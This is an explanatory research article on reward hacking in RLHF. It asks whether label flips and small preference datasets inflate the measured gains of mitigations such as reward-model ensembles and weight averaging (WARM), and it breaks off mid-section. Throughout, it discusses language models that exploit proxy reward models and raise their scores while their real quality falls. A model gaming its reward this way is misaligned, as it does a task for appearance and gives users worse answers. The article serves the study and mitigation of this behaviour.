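# How Injected Label Noise and Small Preference Datasets Inflate the Measured Gains of Reward Hacking Mitigations

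## What does a synthetic gold-reward experiment measure, and what would count as an inflated gain?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a system's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For a language model that learns from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on pairwise preferences to give any response a single number. Developers use preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they like better. From a limited number of these choices, the reward model learns to score responses that no person has seen, and some of its scores are wrong. If training pushes hard enough for high scores, the language model drifts towards responses that the reward model rates too highly, and its answers get worse while its score keeps rising.

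Much of the evidence for proposed reward hacking mitigations comes from experiments that use a large model as the judge instead of humans. These experiments are easy to repeat, and the experimenter can choose how many preference labels there are and how many of them are wrong. Both choices can change how effective a mitigation looks, so a reported benefit is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment was set up.

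### From preferences to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields pairs (six from four responses, 36 from nine), and each pair contains a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ to the same prompt x.

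What connects these choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss. A pair that it ranks incorrectly by two points adds 2.13 and changes the model's parameters much more. A pair has this same larger effect if the model ranks it correctly by two points but the label is wrong.

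The reward model's loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. The zero point of a reward scale is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of zero point changes any gain reported as a percentage.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. Nothing in the language model changes, but picking winners shifts the distribution of its answers, and the shift grows with n. Researchers measure the shift as a KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average, over the responses that come out, of the logarithm of how much likelier the optimized procedure makes them than the original model did. For best-of-n they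 generally use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0 for n = 1, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 8.4 for n = 12,500.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, commonly believed to be exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true distance can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n draws hardly ever repeat a response, roughly when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. At n = 12,500, that response would have to be rarer than one in 150 million, and a short factual answer may well be more common than that. The error is fairly harmless when comparing two reward models, since both can use the same n.

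The other method is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the language model itself in small steps towards higher reward. Here developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

with π the model in training, π₀ its starting point and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for it. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

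The same team used human judges to show what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained a range of summarization models against one reward model, with different penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted improvement, and its scores eventually became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. This effect, called overoptimization, therefore occurs with human judges, whatever one concludes about the synthetic experiments that followed.

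### The synthetic setup

Each point on such a curve requires new human comparisons, and fitting a law to the curve takes many points. To avoid collecting these comparisons, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This model is the experiment's gold reward model, and a response is by definition better if its gold score is higher.

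They then had a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, scored each response with the gold model, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. Next they optimized a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO. During optimization, they also scored the responses with the gold model, but did not use those scores to optimize the language model. Overoptimization appears when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

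Gao and colleagues added no noise to the labels. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly tied. They also tried drawing labels at random, which gave noisier results, and kept the deterministic rule. Overoptimization still occurred, even though their proxies learned from labels more consistent than any group of people would supply.

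For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed a simple curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance,

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β (unrelated to the penalty above) governs the decline. The score peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the fit had log d in place of the last d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

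If a method leaves α unchanged and lowers β from β₀ to β₁, it raises the gold score at distance d by (β₀ − β₁)d², which is proportional to the KL distance. Evaluating the same method at twice the KL distance therefore doubles its measured benefit. The stopping rule also matters. If every method runs to the end of a fixed budget, the measured benefit includes all the damage a method avoided after the baseline's peak. Comparing peak scores avoids this, but finding a peak requires gold scores, which outside a synthetic experiment would have to come from people. Gao and colleagues saw a version of this with the KL penalty. In their runs, the gold score depended only on the KL distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the score at a given distance, though they cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

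The gold curve measures only agreement with one particular model. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work, because the experiment leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They also worried that reward models resemble one another too much for the results to transfer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) leaves that concern open. It takes its 32-billion-parameter gold model and its proxies from the same Qwen3 family, so part of a measured advantage could reflect preferences that the family shares rather than human ones.

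### Three families of remedy

A prediction ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, trained on the same pairs from different random starting points, into one score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Weight averaging also starts from several reward models, but it averages their parameters into one, so only a single model has to be run. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that models with the same pretraining stay close enough for their average to work as a reward model.

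Regularizers add a term to the training objective that keeps a model close to something already reliable, as the KL penalty does for the language model. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds a text-generation loss to the reward model's training to keep it from distorting the features the model learned when it was trained to generate text.

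To test any of these mitigations, the experimenter runs the same pipeline with and without it. The mitigation gain is the gold score with the mitigation minus the gold score without it.

### When a gain is inflated

Two settings of the experiment bear directly on that difference. One is the flip rate, ε, the fraction of preference pairs whose preferred and rejected responses the experimenter swaps before training the proxy. Gao and colleagues used ε = 0; Coste and colleagues also ran their experiments with a quarter of the pairs flipped, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In the simplest version, every pair is equally likely to be swapped. The swaps change only the training labels, not the gold model that grades the final responses, so each flip is an error by definition, whereas a disagreement between two people is not necessarily an error by either of them.

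The other setting the experimenter chooses is the number of pairs, N. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on noiseless labels and also on labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the noiseless choices. Unlike uniform flips, such reversals cluster on pairs whose gold scores are close. The best gold score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of log N under both labelings. This growth is slow, since the square root of log N rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over their 500-fold range of data. They compared no mitigations, but their result shows that the score of an ordinary proxy, the baseline in every mitigation gain, depends on the experimenter's choice of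 N.

Write g(ε, N) for the mitigation gain at a given flip rate and number of pairs, with the amount of optimization held fixed. A developer who wants to use the method will have labels of some quality and in some quantity; call these conditions ε* and N*. The reported gain is inflated if

g(ε, N) > g(ε*, N*),

that is, if it is larger under the experimenter's settings than it would be under the conditions of use.

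On this definition, label noise alone does not inflate a gain. If annotators mislabel a quarter of pairs, and their errors resemble random flips, then an experiment with ε = 0.25 measures the relevant gain, and one with clean labels may understate it. Showing that a gain is inflated therefore requires evidence that it grows with the flip rate or shrinks as the number of pairs increases, and that real preference data are cleaner or more plentiful than the experimental data, or contain different kinds of errors. Synthetic experiments can establish the first condition but not the second, which is also harder to state precisely because human error may not reduce to a single rate ε*.

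### Points and percentages

There is a cheaper way for a gain to look large. Take an invented method that adds 0.20 points of gold score whatever the state of the labels:

| Labels | Score without the method | Score with it | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| A quarter flipped | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 50% |

The flips lowered the baseline but did not change how many points the method adds, so the percentage gain rose from 20 to 50. A reader who sees only the last column will conclude that the method is especially good at resisting noise. The definition above measures gains in points, and by that measure the gain is not inflated.

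Percentage gains also depend on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues recentred their scores so that the unoptimized language model averages zero. On that scale, a percentage gain compares how much optimization improves the score with and without the method. If the zero were one point lower, the same four scores would be 2.00, 2.20, 1.40 and 1.60, and the gains would be 10% and 14% instead of 20% and 50%. When a baseline score is close to zero, almost any percentage is possible.

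A gain in points does not depend on where the gold score's zero is set, but it does depend on the unit. Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to unit variance, and Aouad and colleagues divided theirs by a fixed standard deviation, so a point in either study means one standard deviation of that study's own gold scores. This allows a fair comparison between clean and flipped labels within a study, but not between studies with different gold models. A win rate, the share of prompts on which the response chosen with the method gets the higher gold score, depends on neither the zero nor the unit, but it ignores how large each win is. Coste and colleagues report win rates alongside their percentages, so readers can check one against the other.

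## Do reward model ensembles help more when a quarter of the labels are flipped?

Coste and colleagues trained the same kinds of ensemble on labels that matched the gold model exactly and on labels with a quarter flipped. Their experiment, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, is an early one with small models, but it directly measures how a mitigation's gain changes with the flip rate. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' advantage over a single reward model rose from about 30% on clean labels to about 75% with flips. It is unclear how much of this rise is extra benefit, because flips also lower the scores of the single models used as the baseline.

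### Five reward models, two sets of labels

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the open Pythia family on 10,000 demonstrations, then had it write two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, which AlpacaFarm's developers had trained on human preferences, scored both answers and served as the gold model. The team made one set of labels that followed these scores and another with a quarter of the labels, or about 11,500, reversed.

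They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and took most of their results from the 44-million size. An ensemble normally had five members, each trained for five passes over the same pairs with the same settings. The members differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the pairs and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score, so in the noisy condition they all learned from the same wrong labels. Training each member on a different part of the data would have made them more varied, but the team decided against it because reward models trained on fewer pairs performed worse.

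With R₁, …, R_k for the members' scores of a response y to a prompt x, the three ways of combining them are:

Mean: R̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

Worst case: R(x, y) = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

Uncertainty-weighted: R(x, y) = R̄(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(x, y) − R̄(x, y))²

The last term is the variance among the members' scores, and λ sets how much it lowers a response's score. Suppose five members give one response the scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all five give another response 1.2. The mean ranks the first response higher, 1.4 to 1.2, because one member overrates it. The worst-case rule gives the first response 0.9 and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.08, so both rank the second higher. None of the rules helps when all five members overrate the same response.

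### Best-of-n sampling

The team ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, so they did not draw fresh answers for every value of n. They collected one pool of N answers per prompt, sorted it by proxy score, and calculated the average result of best-of-n over all possible subsets of size n:

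gold score at n = Σᵢ₌ₙᴺ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · G(i).

Here G(i) is the gold score of the answer with the i-th lowest proxy score, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from N. The default pool in the study's code repository, *llm_optimization*, has 12,600 answers. At n = 12,500, the answer with the highest proxy score therefore has a weight of n/N, or 99%. The headline percentages are calculated from each prompt's final score, which depends almost entirely on the gold score of that one answer.

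On clean labels, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models finished up to about 30% above the average of their five members used individually. With a quarter of the labels flipped, they finished up to about 75% above it (the abstract gives a maximum of 70%). The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization in either condition, while the plain mean overoptimized only with flipped labels.

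The average of five single models is a reasonable baseline, since a developer who trains one reward model does not know in advance how good it will be. Validation loss, the usual check on data held back from training, would not have been a reliable guide. On clean labels, the member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. However, the ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of using more compute.

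The flipped labels imitated annotators and also made overoptimization easier to see. When Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' earlier best-of-n experiments with different model and dataset sizes, they used flipped labels "to highlight overoptimization", which they had found difficult to observe with the amount of sampling they could run. A method that prevents a decline helps less when there is hardly any decline. The 30% gain on clean labels therefore probably comes more from ranking answers better throughout than from preventing overoptimization at the end.

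Overoptimization can occur in this setup even without flipped labels, though. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a follow-up that Coste co-authored, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used the same gold model, the same policy size and best-of-n up to 12,500, apparently with unflipped labels. They trained their proxies with low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights. The gold score of their single model began to fall at large n, and ensembles significantly outperformed it.

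### A bigger gain or a weaker baseline

A rise from 30% to 75% multiplies the relative gain by 2.5. Coste and colleagues plotted the underlying gold scores but gave no table of values. The percentages alone are still enough to bound how much the gain in points rose.

If the single model scores 1.00 on clean labels, the ensemble scores 1.30, a gain of 0.30 points. If the single model scores b with a quarter of the labels flipped, the ensemble scores 1.75b, a gain of 0.75b points. The two gains are equal when b is 0.40. Flipping labels should not improve the ensemble, so 1.75b should be at most 1.30, which means b should be at most about 0.74.

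| Single-model score with flips (b) | Ensemble score with flips | Gain in points | Relative to the clean gain of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | the same |
| 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 1.4 times |
| 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.56 | 1.9 times |

Measured in points, flipping the labels at most roughly doubled the gain. It may have left the gain unchanged, and it reduced the gain if b was below 0.40. A doubling is hard to believe because it requires an ensemble that loses nothing when a quarter of its training labels are wrong. The calculation assumes that both maxima are accurate and that the two percentages share the same zero on the gold scale.

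Win rates avoid the problem of the zero, and Coste and colleagues reported them for the same 44-million-parameter ensembles. The table gives each ensemble's average win rate, in percent, against the five single models. The standard deviation across those five was 0.6 to 1.3 points in best-of-n and 2.9 to 3.5 points under PPO.

| Rule | Best-of-n, clean | Best-of-n, 25% flipped | PPO, clean | PPO, 25% flipped |
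|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 60.2 |
| Worst case | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 57.2 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 63.0 |

The ensembles' advantage over single models grew in all six comparisons when labels were flipped, but not by much. In best-of-n, it grew by 1.2 percentage points for the worst-case rule and 1.0 for the uncertainty-weighted rule. A win rate over 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so either change could be chance. The mean's advantage grew by 2.9 points, the largest increase in the table, even though it was the only rule that overoptimized with flipped labels, because the single models got worse by more than it did.

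The percentages and win rates suggest that flipping labels did not make the two conservative rules win much more often. Their larger percentage gain must come mainly from a smaller denominator, wider winning margins, or both. Wider margins are plausible because an ensemble that avoids an occasional disastrous answer can raise the average considerably while winning on few additional prompts. Even on clean labels, ensembles using these rules won about 57% of comparisons, so their advantage does not come only from injected noise.

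Anyone with modest computing resources could settle the question of points. The *llm_optimization* repository includes the gold-labelled preference data, the small model from which the team trained its 44-million-parameter proxies, and the pool of answers with their gold scores, which took the most computing to produce. Retraining five small reward models under each condition and running the supplied script would give the gold score at every n.

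### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

When Coste and colleagues trained with PPO for 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization and reached better final scores than the alternatives, but the gold score still declined somewhat. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably reducing performance.

The main comparison used the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. On clean labels, this was 0.01 for the single models and all three ensembles. With flipped labels, it stayed at 0.01 for the single models and the two conservative ensembles but rose to 0.1 for the mean ensemble. So noise made the mean less robust in PPO, as it did in best-of-n. Tuning every method this way is fair, but a developer without a gold model could not do it.

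For single models, the penalty that gives the highest final score can differ from the one that prevents overoptimization. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a single model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimizing, 20 times the 0.01 that was enough for the conservative ensembles, and its performance suffered significantly. This ratio comes only from flipped labels. The team also tried the range of penalties on clean labels but did not state an equivalent ratio.

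The strength of the penalty also affects how large the ensembles' advantage appears. With flipped labels, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules matched or beat the average single model at every penalty the team tried, and their lead was clearest when the penalty was small. A strong penalty already limits how far a policy can exploit any reward model's errors, so an experiment with a weak penalty will tend to show a larger gain from ensembling, whether or not labels are flipped.

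*InfoRM* (2024), which proposed a different remedy, also compared clean labels with 25% flips, using Pythia proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters and another 7-billion-parameter gold model. The flips made PPO against a single reward model much less stable and caused marked overoptimization. This supports the view that flips weaken the baseline, but it does not show how much more an ensemble gains. The penalty values in the two studies are not directly comparable. In *InfoRM*, raising the single model's penalty above 0.001 harmed its final performance, while Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 200 times that size to stop overoptimization. Much of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten makes the same penalty ten times weaker relative to them.

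Coste and colleagues also tested two harder conditions. They extended PPO to 10,000 steps with 25% flips and a penalty of 0.01, and the ensembles remained stable. When they raised the flip rate to 35%, the ensembles again improved performance and reduced overoptimization, in both best-of-n and PPO. They gave no percentage gains at 35%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit keeps growing with the flip rate.

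### Disagreement among the members

If flips make the members' scores less reliable in different ways, the members should disagree more. Coste and colleagues checked this by tracking the variance among the five scores during PPO. On clean labels, the variance started low, then almost tripled when they optimized the mean but increased only slightly under the uncertainty-weighted rule. With 25% flips, the variance started much higher. It grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when they optimized the mean, but rose by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.1.

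Noise raised the level of disagreement among the reward models but not its rate of growth. When the language model was optimized against the mean reward, it moved towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, to a similar degree with clean and flipped labels. That fits the idea that optimization pushes the model towards responses that some ensemble members overrate. The small increase in disagreement under the uncertainty-weighted rule is weaker evidence, because this rule subtracts the variance from the reward, so training directly aimed for low variance. Only the gold score can show that the answers improved.

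Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a variance can reveal. In their simplest case, each member's error is the sum of a shared part c, the same for all J members, and a separate part u, independent from one member to the next. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] · Var(u).

Averaging five reward models removes 80% of the variance from errors that are independent across members, and none of the variance from errors they share. Disagreement between members depends only on the independent errors. By this account, the high initial disagreement under noise means that flipping labels increased the errors that averaging can reduce. That is a good reason to expect the ensemble's gain in points to increase somewhat.

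How much the flips enlarged the shared errors is unknown. All five members trained on the same wrong labels, so they may well have learned some of the same errors, which add nothing to the variance. Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because the scores would be the same if the responses really were that much better or worse. Finding it takes an outside measure of quality, such as the gold score. They also showed that disagreement can overstate harmful error. If one member scores every response to a prompt a point higher than the others do, the variance goes up, but the mean still ranks those responses in the same order.

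Their first formula also suggests why adding members soon helps little. Going from three members to four reduces the mean's error by Var(u)/12, and going from four to five reduces it by Var(u)/20. In the experiments, Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four, but in most cases little from four to five. The uncertainty-weighted rule was not very sensitive to λ, so its advantage does not seem to depend on careful tuning.

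### Model size and other limits

Across the model sizes that Coste and colleagues tested, the experiments do not show ensembles helping less as reward models grow, even though larger models make fewer errors and might leave an ensemble less to correct. With 25% of labels flipped and best-of-n, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble won 61.3% of comparisons when its members had 7 million parameters, 58.2% at 44 million and 73.8% at 1.3 billion. Under PPO it won 59.0%, 63.0% and 63.1% at the same sizes, although training with the largest members ran for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because the language model improved more slowly against them. Averaging the members' rewards did worst under PPO with the smallest members, winning only 50.8% of comparisons.

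The jump to 73.8%, measured with flipped labels, is the largest advantage in the study. The team also compared model sizes on clean labels, but presented those results as bar charts of final gold scores and gave clean win rates only for the 44-million-parameter size. The jump may have occurred because a 1.3-billion-parameter model has more capacity to memorize wrong labels in five passes, which would leave each ensemble member with more errors of its own. Clean win rates at that size would test this explanation. If the ensemble also won about 74% on clean labels, the cause would have to be model size, not the flips. The team also varied the number of training pairs, with and without flips.

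The standard deviations understate how uncertain these comparisons are. They measure variation among the five single models, which were all compared with the same ensemble, and not how much the result would change if the team trained five new models. Reusing the ensemble's members as the baseline avoids training extra models, but it leaves the study with essentially one ensemble for each combination of rule, model size and label condition.

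All the prompts came from one dataset, and all the language models and proxies from one family. Coste and colleagues asked for replications on other datasets and with larger models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a partial replication with OPT, a different family, using 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. When PPO optimised against a single reward model, the gold score again rose and then fell. Three scoring layers on one shared network did better, and roughly matched an ensemble of three separate reward models with fewer computing resources. Because the benefit appears in a second family, a quirk of Pythia is an unlikely explanation, but this replication does not compare clean labels with flipped ones.

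A higher gold score also does not guarantee a correct answer. Coste and colleagues printed sample answers to a request for the closest airport to Seattle. After PPO against a single reward model, the answer repeated near-identical sentences about a "major hub" at length, which the ensembles prevented. But the best-of-n answers selected with the three ensembles placed the airport 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away, and the answer after PPO with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble put it about 70 miles east of the city. The gold model penalizes the repetition that the ensembles removed, but it may not detect the factual errors that remained.

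Researchers still use both parts of this design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs as a standard protocol for simulating noisy annotation. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble has become a baseline for newer methods. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared it with a method that needs only one reward model. For each response, their method calculates how much the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to change to switch training from encouraging that response to discouraging it, or the reverse. Responses that need only a small change count for less in training. On AlpacaFarm and a summarization task, with Pythia and the newer Qwen2.5 models, their method had the highest gold-model win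 rate in most settings.

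## Does averaging the weights of reward models protect against flipped labels?

Weight averaging protects reward models a little against flipped labels. Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM) partly as a defense against wrong labels. In their main example, flipping a quarter of the training labels lowered accuracy on new summaries by about five percentage points, and averaging the weights of two models recovered less than one of those points. In best-of-n sampling, WARM's advantage over a single reward model was nearly twice as large with flipped labels as without them. But their headline result, a 79.4% win rate, comes from runs with no injected flips.

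### Turning several reward models into one

WARM starts from a single pretrained language model. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from Google's PaLM family to summarize Reddit posts. They then added a layer that outputs a score and trained only that layer at first. Every reward model started with this same trained layer.

Next, they ran the full reward-model training several times on the same preference pairs. The runs saw the pairs in different orders and used slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off some of the network's units at random during training). They also started from different points in the summarization training, after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The last step averages each parameter across the M finished models:

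φ_WARM = (1/M) Σᵢ φᵢ.

The saving over a prediction ensemble comes only when the model is used, since a developer still pays for M training runs.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually ruins them. Networks trained from scratch can store the same features in different places, and a blend of two arrangements need not work like either. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model stay close enough together to avoid this, a property called linear mode connectivity. For any mixing weight λ between 0 and 1,

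Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂),

so the blended model is at least as accurate as the blend of the two accuracies. Ramé and colleagues observed this in their reward models but did not prove it.

Over such a short distance, a model's score changes almost linearly with its parameters. The averaged model's score is therefore close to the average of the separate scores, so weight averaging approximates a prediction ensemble with less compute. On clean labels the two methods were almost equally accurate. Either method helps only if the models differ. Averaging two checkpoints from one training run improved accuracy less than averaging models from two separate runs.

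### Accuracy with a quarter of the labels swapped

To find where the two methods differ, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, trained reward models on the result, and combined the models in pairs with each method. They measured accuracy as the share of response pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the response labeled as preferred. In a swapped training pair, that response is the wrong one, so high accuracy on swapped pairs means that the model has memorized errors.

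The table gives the approximate range of accuracies in their main example, covering the two single models and both combinations.

| Pairs | Accuracy, % | More accurate combination |
|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45 to 49 | Prediction ensemble |
| Training, correct labels | 89.4 to 90.2 | Prediction ensemble, slightly |
| Validation, same kind of summaries | 76.6 to 77.8 | Similar, or weight averaging |
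| Test, summaries from other models | 70.8 to 71.6 | Weight averaging |

Weight averaging scored lower than the prediction ensemble on the training pairs and higher on unfamiliar ones, as expected if it memorizes less. The pattern held across many pairs of reward models. Weight averaging scored up to about 6 points lower on pairs with swapped labels, while the two methods differed by at most 2 points on other pairs.

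These gaps are small compared with the accuracy lost to the flipped labels. With clean labels and the same training settings, accuracy on the test pairs was between 75.8% and 76.5%. Flipping labels lowered it by about five points, while the best and worst models in the last row differ by less than one point.

Weight averaging also left most of the memorization in place. A reward model that is right on 77% of validation pairs would agree with about 23% of swapped labels if it had memorized nothing. These models agreed with 45% to 49%, roughly 25 points more, and weight averaging reduced that excess by at most about 4 points. Averaging more than two models might reduce it further. Random flips may also poorly represent memorization on human data, where reward models mainly memorize pairs with a large margin, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026).

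### Why averaging weights shrinks rare features

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model adapted from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023). In this model, an input consists of separate features, and each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. The variable f is 1 if a run has learned the feature and 0 if it has not.

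The simplified reward model has two layers. The first selects the feature by multiplying it by f. The second gives the feature a weight that is also proportional to f, since weighting the feature serves no purpose in a run that ignores it. In a single run, the feature's influence on the score is therefore f × f, which equals f because f is either 0 or 1.

A prediction ensemble multiplies first and averages afterwards. Over many runs, the feature's influence becomes

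average of (f × f) = average of f = p.

Weight averaging averages each layer first and multiplies afterwards:

(average of f) × (average of f) = p × p = p².

With a finite number of runs M, the expected influence after weight averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M, which falls towards p² as M grows. Take one feature that every run learns (p = 1) and another that one run in five learns (p = 0.2):

| Feature | Prediction ensemble | Weights of 2 runs | Weights of 6 runs | Weights of very many runs |
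|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Suppose that five of the rare features favor the worse response and the common feature favors the better one. With very many runs, the prediction ensemble scores the two responses equally, because the five rare features contribute 0.2 each and the common feature contributes 1. With weight averaging, the rare features contribute only 0.2 in total, so the better response wins by 1 to 0.2. If the rare features are the details that a run uses to memorize wrong labels, weight averaging will weaken the memorized errors and leave the general pattern unchanged.

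The argument depends heavily on that "if", because the simplified model contains no wrong labels. Every feature in it points to the correct answer, and the formula for the second layer assumes unlimited training data, which would leave nothing to memorize. The derivation shows that weight averaging suppresses rare features, but whether memorized flips are rare in this sense has to be tested empirically. All the runs trained on the same flipped pairs, and the modest drop in memorization suggests that they memorized many of the same ones.

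The argument also cannot hold literally for deep networks. Ramé and colleagues note that with L layers, p² would become p to the power L. In a 24-layer network, a feature that nine runs in ten had learned would keep only 8% of its influence. Averaging would therefore remove much of what the runs had learned, but Ramé and colleagues' averaged model lost less than a point on correctly labelled training pairs.

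### Shortcuts that every run learns

A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full influence, even if it is unrelated to quality. If every reward model favors long summaries, the averaged model will too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. Weight averaging can even strengthen such a shortcut relative to features that fewer runs learn. If half the runs also learn to recognize a subtle factual error, that skill has half the influence of the length shortcut in a prediction ensemble, but only a quarter after weight averaging.

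Lin and colleagues derived the same effect for two models. A feature that both models have learned counts twice as much as a feature that only one has learned in a prediction ensemble, and four times as much after weight averaging. This helps if the shared features are reliable and hurts if they are misleading. In their image experiments, which averaged predictions, the gain depended heavily on the models making different mistakes. With 32 misleading color patches in each image, combining two networks raised accuracy from about 71% to 79% in the mildest test. With a single misleading color, accuracy improved little because both networks had learned it.

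In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) ran the most direct test of how weight averaging affects shared shortcuts. They planted shortcuts in movie reviews, such as a special token that gave away whether the review was positive. They then trained six language models, each with a different shortcut, and averaged the weights. The averaged model used the shortcuts hardly better than chance and did slightly better than the original models on ordinary reviews. When two models shared one shortcut and each also had one of its own, averaging preserved the shared shortcut with a small loss and erased the other two. However, each model had its own training data, which makes unshared shortcuts much more likely than in WARM, where all the runs learn from the same pairs.

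Random flips can push reward models towards a common shortcut. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which leaves the labels with no information about preferences. If all the runs learn to favor length, averaging their weights will not remove the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that prediction ensembles have the same weakness, because if the members share a bias, the optimized language model converges to the one that their biased average favors. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that training against WARM also amplified a bias that all its reward models shared.

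### Best-of-n sampling with and without flips

Accuracy on fixed pairs only roughly predicts what happens under optimization, so Ramé and colleagues also used WARM to choose summaries. They trained one set of reward models on unaltered labels and another with 25% of the labels swapped. A larger PaLM reward model, called the control, graded the chosen summaries as a gold reward model would. In the main experiments, however, the training labels came not from the control but from PaLM-L, a still larger model prompted to reason about each pair and pick the better summary.

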